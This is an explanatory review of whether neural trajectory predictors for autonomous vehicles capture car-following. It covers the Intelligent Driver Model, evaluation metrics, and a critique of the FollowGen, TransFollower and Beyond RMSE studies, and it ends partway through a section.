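# Whether learned trajectory predictors for autonomous vehicles capture how cars follow one another

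## How car-following is described and how vehicle motion is predicted

An autonomous vehicle plans its path and speed several seconds ahead, so it needs to predict where the vehicles around it will be. This is called trajectory prediction, or motion forecasting. The software that does it is now usually a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values that engineers tune on recordings of real traffic until its output resembles what the recorded vehicles did next.

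On a busy road, a vehicle's next move depends heavily on the vehicle in front of it. Traffic engineers call this dependence car-following. They have studied it since the 1950s and describe it with short equations that have a few parameters, such as the driver's desired speed and following distance. A neural network trained on traffic recordings contains no such equation unless someone builds one in. It may have learned the same regularity from the data, or it may have learned something else that usually predicts positions closely. Average error alone rarely distinguishes between these possibilities, and the difference matters most when the car ahead does something unusual.

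### Two cars in one lane

When one car follows directly behind another on a motorway, the car in front is the leader and the car behind is the follower. The gap is the distance between the follower's front bumper and the leader's rear bumper. Dividing the gap by the follower's speed gives the time gap. For example, a follower driving at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a gap of 40 m has a time gap of 1.6 s.

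Time headway is the time between the leader's front bumper and the follower's front bumper passing the same point, so unlike the time gap, it includes the time the leader's own length takes to pass. If the leader is 5 m long and travels at the same speed as the follower, the headway is 45/25 = 1.8 s. Loulizi, Bichiou and Rakha (2019), in *Steady-State Car-Following Time Gaps*, explain that both measures are used because engineers want to know the traffic flow at a point on the road, which is the inverse of the average headway there, while the time gap is the part of the headway that depends on the driver. UN Regulation No. 157, in the text that Lexploria reproduces, sets the minimum following distance of an automated lane-keeping system as its speed multiplied by a minimum time gap.

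Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, and a short one is a warning of danger. If a car at 25 m/s is 40 m behind a leader that has slowed to 20 m/s, it closes in at 5 m/s and the time to collision is 8 s. If both drive at 25 m/s, the gap never closes and the time to collision is undefined, even when the follower is only 5 m behind, so the lack of a short time to collision does not mean the follower is safe.

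Drivers vary widely in the time gap they leave, both from one another and from one moment to the next, so there is no single correct gap for a predictor to learn. Loulizi and colleagues used radar measurements from seven people who drove instrumented cars on their ordinary trips near Washington, DC. They kept only moments of steady following, when the two cars' speeds were within 5% of each other and there was hardly any acceleration. Between 90 and 108 km/h, the seven drivers' average time gaps ranged from 0.98 s to 1.68 s. At higher speeds, one driver left 0.48 s at one moment and 2.99 s at another.

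### The Intelligent Driver Model

A car-following model is an equation that gives the follower's acceleration (or speed) from its own speed, the gap and the leader's speed. Angah, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Car-Following Dynamics from Trajectory Data through Deep Learning*, identify the 1958 General Motors model as the foundation for many later ones. It makes the follower's acceleration proportional to the speed difference between the two cars one reaction time earlier. This is intuitive but fails in obvious cases. In this model, a follower 2 m behind an equally fast leader does not brake, and a driver on an empty road does not speed up.

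Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, point out these faults and others. One later model tied speed to the gap alone, and by their estimate it implies accelerations of around 30 m/s², three times that of free fall. Their own proposal was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which has since become a standard reference. Treiber and Kesting, in *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies*, a chapter of their textbook, write it as

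$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0+\max\left(0,\; vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right).$$

Here $\dot v$ is the follower's acceleration, $v$ its speed, $s$ the gap, and $\Delta v$ the closing speed, positive when the follower is faster. The other symbols are parameters that describe a driver: maximum acceleration $a$, comfortable braking $b$, desired speed $v_0$, desired time gap $T$, the minimum gap $s_0$ kept even at a standstill, and an exponent $\delta$, usually 4, which sets how late the driver reduces acceleration when approaching $v_0$.

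The 1 in the bracket represents full acceleration. The next term reduces it more and more as the speed nears $v_0$, so on an empty road the car settles at its desired speed. The last term compares $s^*$, the gap the driver currently wants, with the actual gap. When both cars are equally fast, the desired gap is $s_0 + vT$. When the follower is closing in, the part with $\Delta v$ lengthens the desired gap, so braking starts well before the actual gap is short. Because of the square, halving the actual gap quadruples the braking.

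Treiber and Kesting analyze how the $\Delta v$ part of the IDM affects a car approaching a standing obstacle. To stop within a distance $s$, a car at speed $v$ needs a constant deceleration of $v^2/(2s)$. The $\Delta v$ part produces a deceleration equal to the square of that value divided by the comfortable deceleration $b$. The simulated driver therefore brakes less than necessary when the necessary deceleration is below $b$, and more than necessary when it is above $b$. In both cases, the necessary deceleration approaches $b$.

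For the pair of cars above, let $a$ be 1 m/s², $b$ 1.5 m/s², $s_0$ 2 m, $T$ 1.5 s and $v_0$ 33.3 m/s (120 km/h). These are ordinary choices. The documentation for openPASS, a driving simulator from the open-source software foundation Eclipse, lists the same desired speed, time gap, minimum gap and exponent.

| | Leader at 25 m/s | Leader at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Free-road part, 1 − (25/33.3)⁴ | 0.68 | 0.68 |
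| Desired gap $s^*$ | 39.5 m | 90.5 m |
| Braking part, ($s^*$/40)² | 0.98 | 5.12 |
| Acceleration | −0.3 m/s² | −4.4 m/s² |

When the two cars travel at the same speed, the gap is about right and the follower eases off the accelerator slightly. When the leader is 5 m/s slower, the same gap is less than half of what the equation requires, so the follower brakes hard.

Both results also show where the IDM departs from people. In the first case, the follower slows down even though its 40 m gap is more than the desired 39.5 m, because the two subtracted terms add up and acceleration reaches zero only at a gap of 47.8 m. Treiber and Kesting list this as a defect because $T$ no longer means what its name suggests near the desired speed. In the second case, braking at 4.4 m/s² is far harder than the situation strictly requires. If the leader holds 20 m/s, a steady 0.3 m/s² would just avoid contact,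 and about 1.6 m/s² would bring the follower to the leader's speed with a 32 m gap, the desired distance at that speed. Treiber and Kesting discuss the model's overreactions for cars that cut in close ahead, and trace them to its design goal of avoiding an accident even if the leader suddenly brakes to a standstill. Human drivers mostly assume that won't happen. The basic equation also has no reaction time, and its developers say it resembles adaptive cruise control more than a person. The IDM is a useful yardstick, but disagreement with it does not by itself prove a predictor wrong.

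Researchers can also use an equation for acceleration to predict a trajectory. *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*, a web page on the model, describes computing the acceleration, holding it constant for a short interval, updating the speed, position and gap, and repeating. Any interval under half a second gives much the same result. Researchers can compare the resulting series of future positions with a neural network's predictions, though the procedure needs the leader's motion as an input.

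### How a learned predictor works

The simplest forecast involves no learning and assumes that each vehicle will continue in a straight line at its current speed. In their survey *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider such constant-velocity models efficient for short forecasts in simple surroundings, but note that they leave out the road and other road users.

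A learned predictor takes in more information than a car-following model. It usually receives a detailed lane map and the tracks of all nearby road users over the past few seconds, including their position, heading, speed and type. Some networks also use raw camera, radar or laser data, which the survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats as a separate category of input. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a network trained on 1.9 billion vehicle tracks that predicts 15 seconds of motion from 2 seconds of history.

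These inputs need not include which vehicle is the leader. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) builds on SIMPL, an efficient open-source network that works in a fairly typical way. SIMPL converts each vehicle's track and each piece of lane into a list of numbers. For every pair of these items, it also receives the distance between them, the direction from one to the other and the difference in heading. For each vehicle, an operation called attention then calculates a weight for every other vehicle and piece of lane, and adds the weighted sum of their lists to the vehicle's own. After a few rounds, the follower's list can contain information about the leader's speed. Pooling is a simpler way to combine neighbours' lists. At each position in the list it keeps, for example, the largest value among the neighbours, without recording which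 vehicle that value came from.

A learned predictor treats the leader as one neighbour among many. Training gives the leader a large weight only as far as that lowers the error on the recordings, and the network can also lower the error by using the follower's own track. A car that has been slowing for the past second will probably keep slowing for the next one, and a network can predict that without using the leader.

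A predictor normally outputs a set of possible futures, each with a probability, because the same past can lead to different futures. For example, a car nearing a junction may turn or go straight on. A network that predicted only one path would have the lowest average error with a path in between, which might be one nobody would drive. Training commonly uses a winner-takes-all rule, which corrects only the one of the network's $K$ predicted futures that is closest to what happened. Konstantinidis and colleagues warn that the others receive no feedback from that example and can end up implausible.

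Predictors also differ in whether they treat vehicles separately or together. Separate, or "marginal", prediction gives each vehicle its own list of possible futures, while joint prediction gives futures for the whole scene. Shi and colleagues write the marginal forecast for $n$ vehicles as a product $p(s_1)p(s_2)\cdots p(s_n)$ and the joint forecast as a single distribution $p(s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_n)$. Marginal prediction still uses the neighbours' past motion, but it does not link the vehicles' futures. Suppose the leader may brake or carry on, and so may the follower. In one of the four combinations, the leader brakes and the follower drives into it. A marginal predictor cannot mark that combination as unlikely, whereas a joint predictor can offer two scenes, one in which both vehicles brake and one in which neither does.

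Marginal forecasts can be combined afterwards, but this is awkward because ten vehicles with six futures each already make about 60 million combinations. Konstantinidis and colleagues compare that approach with networks trained on whole scenes from the start. Marginal forecasts may still suit a planner better, even though joint prediction seems the obvious choice for car-following. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes a planner that works better with marginal forecasts, because a joint forecast commits the surrounding vehicles to one behaviour and so pushes the planner into the matching one.

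### Scoring a prediction

The standard scores measure displacement, the distance between a predicted position $\hat y_t$ and the recorded position $y_t$. Over $T$ moments,

$$\text{ADE}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t-y_t\rVert,\qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert \hat y_T-y_T\rVert,\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t-y_t\rVert^2}.$$

ADE is the average displacement error, FDE is the final displacement error, and RMSE is the root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight. If a predictor has the follower continuing at 25 m/s while the real driver brakes at 1 m/s², the forecast is 0.5, 2 and 4.5 m too far ahead after one, two and three seconds. The ADE is then 2.3 m, the FDE 4.5 m and the RMSE 2.9 m. For predictors that output several futures, researchers often report the smallest error among the top six or so (minADE), so a network scores well if any one of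 them is close to what happened. Tolstaya and colleagues prefer to weight each future's error by its probability, so a network scores worse when the future it rates most likely is wrong.

A noticeable error in car-following behaviour may produce only a small error in position. If a driver starts braking at 1 m/s² one second late, the car is only half a metre further ahead at the end of that second than if the driver had braked on time. The scores also ignore the direction of the error, so predicting a follower 2 m too close to its leader counts the same as predicting it 2 m too far back.

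Most published scores come from open-loop tests, in which researchers give the predictor a recorded past and compare its forecast with the recorded future. The forecast doesn't affect the rest of the recording. In a closed-loop test, the model's output moves a simulated vehicle, and the next input reflects that movement. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, test a planner on nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark built from real driving logs. Closed-loop tests reveal faults that open-loop tests hide. If a simulated follower drives slightly too fast, its gap shrinks a little at every step, until the network is handling situations that rarely occur in its training data.

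### Forecasting the leader and forecasting the follower

Put the autonomous vehicle into the pair of cars and there are two separate problems, depending on which car it is.

If the autonomous vehicle is the follower, it has to predict whether, when and how hard its leader will brake. The IDM alone is little help because it takes the leader's motion as given. Predicting that motion with the IDM would require applying it to the leader and the car ahead of the leader, which the sensors may not see. The leader may also brake for a traffic light, a pedestrian or a bus stop.

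When the autonomous vehicle is the leader, the task is to predict how the driver behind will respond, which depends on a plan the vehicle has not yet chosen. Car-following models are meant for this situation, but most predictors do not address it. Tolstaya and colleagues call these predictors "passive" because they forecast everyone's motion from the past alone and must average over whatever the autonomous vehicle might do. In 2026, Distelzweig and colleagues still describe most existing models this way. Conditional prediction instead takes a candidate plan for the autonomous vehicle as an extra input and forecasts the others' motion given that plan.

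Tolstaya and colleagues illustrate strong dependence with a car closely following another, since the follower will probably respond at once when the car ahead brakes or accelerates. When their network also received the other vehicle's future path, its probability-weighted error fell about 10%, from 3.49 m to 3.14 m, over more than 8 million pairs of vehicles. The best-of-six error fell by only 3%.

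That gain may not fully reflect real responses. During training, the extra input was the path that the other vehicle really took, which reflects both its influence on other vehicles and its responses to them. Followers in recordings brake largely because their leaders brake, so a network that receives a follower's future braking as input can learn to make the leader's braking more probable. If an autonomous vehicle used that network to test the effect of its own braking, the network would wrongly predict that the traffic ahead becomes more likely to slow down too. Mutual information, the measure of dependence that Tolstaya and colleagues propose, is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which car is responding to the other. Some designs impose a direction. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) mentions M2I, which labels one vehicle of a pair the influencer and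 the other the reactor.

Another solution is to use a network that advances all vehicles in short steps, as Distelzweig and colleagues do with SMART. At each step, the network predicts every vehicle's next small movement from the scene so far, and they then replace the autonomous vehicle's predicted movement with the planned one. Since each vehicle's movement depends only on earlier steps, the plan cannot make the leader slow down in advance. The network may still have learned coincidences within each step, though, because two cars that brake together for the same red light look much like one car responding to the other. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues more generally that feeding an action into a predictive model does not by itself identify how the world would respond to an action nobody took.

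### Three meanings of "capture"

A claim that a predictor captures car-following can mean that its predicted positions are close to the recorded ones, as measured by open-loop displacement error. This is a weak test in steady traffic. If two cars travel 40 m apart at a constant 25 m/s, a constant-velocity forecast has zero displacement error, even though it doesn't model how a driver responds to the car ahead.

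It can also mean that the predictor matches distributions, so that over many simulated cars, each gap, time gap and acceleration occurs as often as in real traffic. Waymo's benchmark for simulated traffic scores roughly this. This standard allows for the scatter that Loulizi and colleagues measured, but the IDM itself does badly by it if every driver gets the same parameters. With the parameters of the worked example, every driver would settle 47.8 m behind a leader travelling at 25 m/s. Matching distributions also reveals little about causes. Simulated drivers who picked realistic gaps and realistic bouts of braking at random, without regard to the car ahead, could match each of these distributions individually.

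In the most demanding sense, a predictor captures car-following if the follower it predicts responds correctly when the leader departs from the recording. Treiber and Kesting give a fairly uncontroversial minimum requirement for the direction of that response. In any sound car-following model, other things equal, a driver's acceleration must fall as the driver's own speed rises, and must never fall because the gap is wider or the leader faster. A learned predictor breaks this rule if its predicted follower brakes harder when the leader speeds up, regardless of its displacement error.

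The size and timing of the response are harder to judge, and they determine whether a disturbance dies out or grows as it passes back along a line of cars (string stability). If the leader braked gently in a recording, nobody knows exactly what that follower would have done had the leader braked hard. Researchers can alter the leader's track and see how the forecast changes, run the predictor in a closed-loop simulation, or compare it with an equation such as the IDM. Using the IDM this way would mean treating 4.4 m/s² as the right answer in a case where many drivers would brake much less.

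## FollowGen, a predictor built only for car-following

A general predictor has to learn from data which of the many nearby vehicles a driver is responding to. A network that receives data on only a leader and a follower does not have this problem. *FollowGen* (You, Gan and colleagues, 2024) presents such a network and justifies it by claiming that deep-learning predictors "frequently overlook detailed car-following behaviors".

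*FollowGen* argues that existing networks model interaction with surrounding vehicles in general, for example through a grid or graph of everyone nearby, whereas car-following consists of small adjustments of speed and distance to one particular car. These adjustments matter most in dense traffic. An autonomous vehicle also has to cope with human drivers ahead of it, who are variable and hard to predict. *Crossfusor* (2024), a forerunner with nearly the same design, had already applied diffusion models, the type of network FollowGen uses, to car-following, although *FollowGen* says nobody had. *Crossfusor* used NGSIM, a widely used set of US traffic recordings.

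All of this concerns how the networks are built. The FollowGen paper never shows a general predictor getting a gap wrong or braking at the wrong moment. Its evidence is a comparison of position errors, so the claim depends on how much that comparison can reveal.

### How the network makes a forecast

Diffusion models are best known for generating images, but they can also forecast trajectories. Training adds random noise to a recorded trajectory in many small steps and teaches a network to estimate the noise. To make a forecast, the model starts from noise alone and removes the estimated noise step by step until a trajectory remains. Different starting noise leads to different trajectories, so the model can produce many forecasts from the same past motion.

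FollowGen predicts the follower's future positions from the past positions and speeds of the leader and the follower, the past spacing between them and their past speed difference. The last two inputs can be calculated from the others by subtraction, so they add no information but save the network some computation. The network receives no information about the map, traffic lights or other cars, and it neither receives nor predicts the leader's future motion.

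After $k$ steps of added noise, the recorded future $x_0$ has become

$$x_k=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_k$ starts near 1 and shrinks with each step, and $\epsilon$ is the noise. In an ordinary diffusion model every component of $\epsilon$ is equally strong. FollowGen instead sets the strengths from the follower's own history. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one moment at a time, processes the follower's past positions and speeds. An attention layer then weights the moments, and a Fourier transform picks out periodic patterns. Averaging the result over time gives a list of numbers $\mu$, and the variance of each noise component is $\log(1+e^{\mu})$, which is always positive. The aim is to tie the forecast to how this car has been moving. The leader plays no part in this step.

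FollowGen brings in the leader's data through cross-attention, which uses the follower's encoded history to weight the parts of the leader's past positions and speeds, and of the spacing and speed difference between the two cars. The result goes into the denoising network, so the leader's past behavior influences each round of noise removal.

The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is mainly the squared error in the estimated noise. You and colleagues add two penalties. Let $d$ be the distance along the road from the predicted follower to the recorded leader, in metres and negative if the follower is in front. Then

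$$L=L_{\text{noise}}+0.001\,L_{\text{spacing}}+0.001\,L_{\text{collision}},\qquad L_{\text{collision}}=e^{-d/2}.$$

The spacing penalty is zero while the follower stays behind the leader. If the follower passes through the leader, the penalty is $d^2/2$ for the first 2 m and then grows linearly. The collision penalty discourages forecasts in which the follower comes very close to the leader.

These two terms are the only knowledge about following that the designers wrote into the loss, and that knowledge is limited. Neither term depends on speed, so a spacing of 10 m incurs the same penalty at walking pace as at 90 km/h, whereas real drivers, like the IDM, keep a longer gap when they drive faster. You et al. also do not report how often predicted followers run into their leaders, with or without the penalties.

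### The Lyft recordings

The data come from 20 self-driving cars that the ride-hailing company Lyft ran for four months along a fixed route in Palo Alto, California. The cars recorded more than 1,000 hours of traffic in scenes of about 25 seconds. In *Large Car-following Data Based on Lyft level-5 Open Dataset*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2023) searched these scenes for pairs of passenger cars that stayed less than 85 m apart on a straight road for more than 16 seconds, with nothing between them, including traffic lights. They found 42,892 cases of a human driver following another human driver and 29,449 of a human following one of Lyft's autonomous vehicles. *Large Car-following Dataset Based on Lyft level-5*, the documentation of the published files, also lists cases of autonomous vehicles following humans, of which You et al. count about 9,000.

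They also give a total distance of more than 150,000 km, as do Li and colleagues in their abstract and the later study *Assessing Markov Property in Driving Behaviors* (2025). This figure is ten times too high. The two main groups total 15,100 km in 460 hours, an ordinary average speed of 33 km/h, while covering 150,000 km in that time would require an average of 326 km/h.

Li and colleagues also calculated how followers spent their time. Behind a human driver, followers held a constant speed in response to the leader 47% of the time, cruised at a speed of their own choosing 15%, and stood still 1%. Behind an autonomous vehicle, the figures were 55%, 15% and 1%. Followers therefore drove at a nearly constant speed about two-thirds of the time. They braked for their leader only 10 or 11% of the time. A forecast that extends the current speed should do well on much of this data.

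In the recordings, vehicles also follow autonomous vehicles at shorter time gaps than they follow human drivers. Li and colleagues estimated these gaps with Newell's model, in which the follower repeats the leader's movement a fixed time later and a fixed distance further back. The average was 1.51 s behind a human driver and 1.34 s behind an autonomous vehicle. A predictor that captures car-following should reproduce this 0.17 s difference, which researchers could check with the existing data. At the recordings' average speed of about 9 m/s, the difference is 1.5 m.

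Two features of the files limit what a network can learn from them. Lyft's originals contain false zero speeds at the start and end of each scene, so Li and colleagues replaced the surrounding second or so with a smooth curve, and they smoothed the accelerations everywhere else. The positions are still good, but the files show less precisely when a driver began to brake. The files also give the position of each car's centre, and FollowGen's penalties do not subtract the cars' length from the distance between centres. Two cars of average length touch when their centres are 4.4 m apart, but at that distance the spacing penalty is still zero and the collision penalty adds about 0.0001 to the loss. The spacing penalty starts only when the follower's centre passes the leader's, after the cars would have overlapped completely.

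### Results at three and five seconds

You et al. compare FollowGen with three other networks: CRAT-Pred (2022), TUTR (2023) and BAT (2024). TUTR was designed for pedestrians. Each cell below gives RMSE, ADE and FDE in metres, then the miss rate, which is the share of forecasts whose final position is more than 2 m off.

| Follower and leader | FollowGen | CRAT-Pred | TUTR | BAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
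| Human behind human, 3 s | 2.80 / 1.62 / 2.18 / 38% | 2.02 / 1.39 / 1.83 / 34% | 2.71 / 1.12 / 1.67 / 34% | 4.02 / 2.50 / 5.18 / 63% |
| Human behind human, 5 s | 3.89 / 1.99 / 3.35 / 49% | 2.76 / 1.87 / 3.62 / 66% | 4.36 / 2.04 / 3.98 / 64% | 7.86 / 4.80 / 12.65 / 91% |
| Human behind AV, 3 s | 1.96 / 1.32 / 1.73 / 33% | 3.73 / 1.86 / 1.83 / 33% | 2.39 / 1.42 / 1.90 / 32% | 1.73 / 1.36 / 2.45 / 49% |
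| Human behind AV, 5 s | 2.48 / 1.60 / 2.58 / 49% | 3.77 / 1.99 / 3.19 / 48% | 2.24 / 2.07 / 4.26 / 53% | 3.38 / 2.38 / 6.15 / 76% |
| AV behind human, 3 s | 2.00 / 1.31 / 1.32 / 19% | 3.31 / 2.04 / 2.39 / 46% | 2.77 / 1.70 / 2.11 / 40% | 2.52 / 1.76 / 3.38 / 54% |
| AV behind human, 5 s | 2.41 / 1.51 / 3.35 / 58% | 3.53 / 2.30 / 3.47 / 62% | 4.00 / 2.40 / 7.49 / 65% | 5.02 / 3.26 / 8.07 / 84% |

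FollowGen's clear success is in predicting an autonomous vehicle that follows a human driver. It has the best score on all four measures at both horizons, and at 3 s its miss rate is less than half that of the next best network, though its lead in predicting final position shrinks to 12 cm by 5 s. This is also the case in which an autonomous vehicle needs a predictor least. The follower is one of Lyft's own cars, and a car's planner already has the car's intended path but needs a forecast of how other people will drive.

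When a human driver follows another human driver, the results give little support to the claim about general predictors. At 3 s, CRAT-Pred and TUTR, the pedestrian network, both beat FollowGen on every measure. CRAT-Pred also has lower RMSE and ADE than FollowGen at 4 s and 5 s. FollowGen does best on final position and miss rate at 5 s, and its miss rate is much lower, at 49% against 64% for the next best. Since RMSE gives large errors more weight, this suggests that FollowGen is more often nearly right but makes some bigger mistakes. The scores do not distinguish mistakes that put the follower too close to its leader from those that put it too far behind.

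When a human driver follows an autonomous vehicle, FollowGen has the lowest ADE and FDE at both horizons, but BAT has the lowest RMSE at 3 s and TUTR has the lowest at 5 s. An autonomous vehicle is in this situation when it needs to predict how the driver behind will respond to it. FollowGen cannot predict that response directly, because it has no input for the leader's future motion. Tolstaya and colleagues call this kind of model a passive predictor.

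Some of the numbers look unstable. TUTR's final error for an autonomous vehicle behind a human is 2.11 m at 3 s, 2.00 m at 4 s and 7.49 m at 5 s, although position errors normally grow steadily with time. You et al. report no error bars or repeated training runs, and do not state how many futures they drew from FollowGen for each case or how they chose the one to score. Given these problems, a difference of a tenth of a metre means little.

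The preprint's text is also an unreliable guide to its results. It compares FollowGen's final error of 3.35 m at 5 s with 5.18 m for BAT, but 5.18 m is BAT's error at 3 s. BAT's error at 5 s is 12.65 m, so the mistake understates FollowGen's advantage. The text also claims an 11% improvement over CRAT-Pred, but the table gives 8%.

FollowGen's error depends more on its own settings than on the choice of network. When one human driver follows another, its RMSE at 3 s is 16.1 m with 50 noise steps, 8.1 m with 100, 2.8 m with 200 and 3.8 m with 500. The error is probably highest at 50 steps because so few steps add too little noise. Under the preprint's noise schedule, the training examples still contain the original trajectory at 78% of its size after 50 steps and at 36% after 200, whereas a forecast has to start from pure noise. You et al. chose 200 steps, and their scores for that setting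 are identical to those in the main comparison, which suggests they chose it using the test cases. They mention no similar tuning for the other three networks.

### Whether the leader's data help

The preprint comes closest to testing car-following in its ablation study, where You and colleagues remove one component at a time and measure the error again. If the component that handles the leader matters, removing it should increase the error. According to the text, removing cross-attention raises the final error for an autonomous vehicle behind a human from 3.35 m to 15.21 m. In the table, however, 15.21 m is the error without the encoder for the follower's history, and the error without cross-attention is 10.78 m. For a human behind an autonomous vehicle, the error without noise scaling is 11.80 m in the text but 12.82 m in the table. For a human behind a human, the table lists the same four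 scores, to four decimal places, for the version without the history encoder and the version without cross-attention. At least one of those rows must be a copying error, so there is no usable result for the most common kind of pair.

Even correct figures would not isolate the leader's influence, because You and colleagues replaced cross-attention with a simple linear layer that apparently still receives the leader's data. They therefore tested how the model processes that data, not whether having it improves the prediction. The weakened versions also have strangely large errors. Without cross-attention, the average error over 5 s for a human driver behind an autonomous vehicle is 8.9 m. A constant-speed forecast would be that far off only if the followers all accelerated or braked at 2.1 m/s² for the full five seconds, but this traffic mostly holds its speed. A network that does so much worse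 than a forecast that ignores the leader probably failed to train properly.

### A fairer comparison

The biggest obstacle is that every network in the study was trained and run only on pairs of following cars. The complaint about general predictors is that the leader's influence gets lost among that of many neighbours. With no other neighbours in the data, a general network in effect becomes a car-following predictor. Even if FollowGen had done better in every comparison, the study would have shown only that it is a better network for two-car data. To test the complaint, researchers would have to run a general predictor on full scenes, with the map and all the neighbours, and compare its forecasts for the vehicles that are following another with FollowGen's.

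Such a comparison also needs simple baselines. The FollowGen paper includes neither a constant-speed forecast nor the IDM. At 3 s, FollowGen's final error for a human behind a human is 2.18 m. A constant-speed forecast would do equally well if followers sped up or slowed down at a steady 0.48 m/s² on average, which is gentle driving. The published scores don't show whether FollowGen beats such a forecast. The IDM needs the leader's motion, but if the leader were assumed to keep its current speed, the IDM could, like FollowGen, work from past data alone. The most direct check would be to retrain FollowGen without the leader's data.

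The measures would have to change too, because none of the four uses a gap, a headway or an acceleration. At 9 m/s, the 2 m that the miss rate tolerates corresponds to 0.22 s of time gap, which is more than the difference between following a human and following an autonomous vehicle. A network could therefore predict the same gap for every follower, missing the best-documented behavioural effect in its training data, and still score almost as well. *Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* (2025) takes headways once a second from several collections of recordings, including Lyft's, and fits distributions to them. Applying the same procedure to forecasts would reveal this error. It would also help to score the moments when the leader brakes separately, since they make up so little of the total.

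*FollowNet* (2023), an earlier benchmark for comparing car-following models, provides recordings in a consistent format and common metrics. Its data and code have been published.

The FollowGen paper does not describe its split between training and test data. Lyft cut continuous drives into short scenes, so the same human follower can appear in several successive cases. For this reason, the dataset's documentation provides driver identities for humans following autonomous vehicles. If successive scenes from one drive are divided between the training and test sets, a network can score well by recognising one driver's habits.

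### TransFollower and the leader's future

*TransFollower* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier network with a narrower task. The network takes four seconds of past spacing, follower speed and speed difference, together with the leader's recorded speed over the next eleven seconds. It outputs the follower's speed for those eleven seconds all at once, and the spacing can then be calculated from the two cars' speeds. It can't forecast real traffic on its own, because the leader's future speed is unknown. But it tests car-following more directly than FollowGen does, because it removes the uncertainty about the leader and leaves only the follower's response to predict.

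The data are 112,597 stretches of car-following by 60 drivers in Shanghai, in cars fitted with radar. The score is the sum of the mean squared errors of spacing (the distance between the cars) and speed, so lower is better. TransFollower scored 8.07, the IDM (a traffic equation) 22.5, an LSTM (a common recurrent network) 31.8 and a plain neural network 50.6. Unlike FollowGen's results, these include errors in spacing and a comparison with a traffic equation, which did better than two of the three networks.

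TransFollower beats the IDM by a large margin, partly because of how the two were compared. Zhu and colleagues fitted one set of IDM parameters for all drivers, so the equation had to treat drivers who keep short gaps the same as drivers who keep long ones. The network could infer something about each driver from the four seconds of history. Fitting the IDM parameters to each driver would have narrowed the margin.

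A more serious problem with using TransFollower to study responses is that the network receives all eleven seconds of the leader's speed at once, so the follower's predicted speed at second 5 can depend on what the leader does at second 8. Zhu and colleagues found that most of the attention weight fell on the leader's speed one to two seconds earlier, which is roughly what a reaction would look like. Some of it fell on later speeds, which they regard as an advantage because it makes the forecast more coherent. Using later speeds may well help the network match recordings, because drivers often see past the leader and brake for the same queue, sometimes before the leader does. The leader's later braking is then a useful clue to the follower's behavior. But if someone edited the leader's track to add a sudden stop, the predicted follower might start to slow down before the stop began. The IDM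 cannot do this, since it uses only the current speeds and gap.

### Work since FollowGen

A peer-reviewed version of FollowGen appeared in *Communications in Transportation Research* in October 2025. In the abstract, You and colleagues repeat the claim that predictors often overlook car-following and add that earlier generative methods are inefficient at applying constraints to forecasts. There seems to be no independent replication of the comparison with CRAT-Pred, TUTR and BAT.

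Other researchers have taken different approaches. *SocialTraj* (2025) cites Crossfusor but uses diffusion to predict interaction among surrounding vehicles in general, the approach that FollowGen was meant to improve on. *Explore the Use of Time Series Foundation Model for Car-Following Behavior Analysis* (Zeng and Yan, 2025) applies Chronos, a ready-made network for forecasting any series of numbers, to data from car-following experiments. *A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity* (2025) organises a car-following network by driving regime, much as Li and colleagues divided the Lyft data into braking, accelerating and steady following.

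*When Context Is Not Enough* (2025) comes closest to testing behaviour. Its network outputs a range of possible responses for the follower and draws one at random at each step. The researchers placed 100 simulated cars in a line behind a leader that smoothly changed its speed, held the new speed and then changed back, with the network driving every follower. They judged the line marginally string stable, meaning that the disturbance was close to the boundary between dying out and growing as it travelled back through the cars, although they had not designed the model for stability. Researchers could run the same test on FollowGen by moving each car along the first half-second of its forecast, predicting again from the new positions, and using every follower as the leader of the car behind it.

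## Testing three highway predictors for human behaviour instead of average error

The FollowGen paper scores its forecasts by position error alone, which does not show whether the predicted drivers behave like people. *Beyond RMSE* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2022, revised 2023) had already tested predictors for human behaviour. The researchers, mostly from the University of Leeds and the British self-driving company Five AI, chose several driving habits known from traffic research, measured them in recordings of real traffic, and applied the same measurements to the output of three predictors. The results are now dated, since the best known of those predictors is from 2018, but the method is less so.

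### Three predictors trained on the same roads

The recordings come from NGSIM. *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Vehicle Trajectories and Supporting Data*, the official description, explains that synchronised video cameras filmed the traffic and software calculated each vehicle's position every tenth of a second. Srinivasan and colleagues used the two motorway sites, US 101 in Los Angeles and the more congested I-80 in Emeryville, near San Francisco. All three predictors used three seconds of past motion to forecast the next five.

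CSP-LSTM, the 2018 network, was a common benchmark for newer predictors. It places a 13-by-3 grid around a vehicle, uses a recurrent network to summarise the past track of each neighbour in the grid, and combines adjacent cells in a way that preserves the vehicles' relative positions. IPBT starts from the road map. It proposes destinations, paths and speed profiles, blends them into a forecast for each vehicle, then checks the forecasts against each other for collisions and revises them.

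BIP-KM also starts from possible destinations, such as staying in the lane or taking an exit. It computes a physically feasible trajectory to each one and uses Bayes' rule to estimate which best fits the vehicle's motion so far. It treats every vehicle as if it were alone on the road, so it cannot respond to a leader. This makes it a useful control, because a behavioural test that BIP-KM passes does not require any reaction to other drivers.

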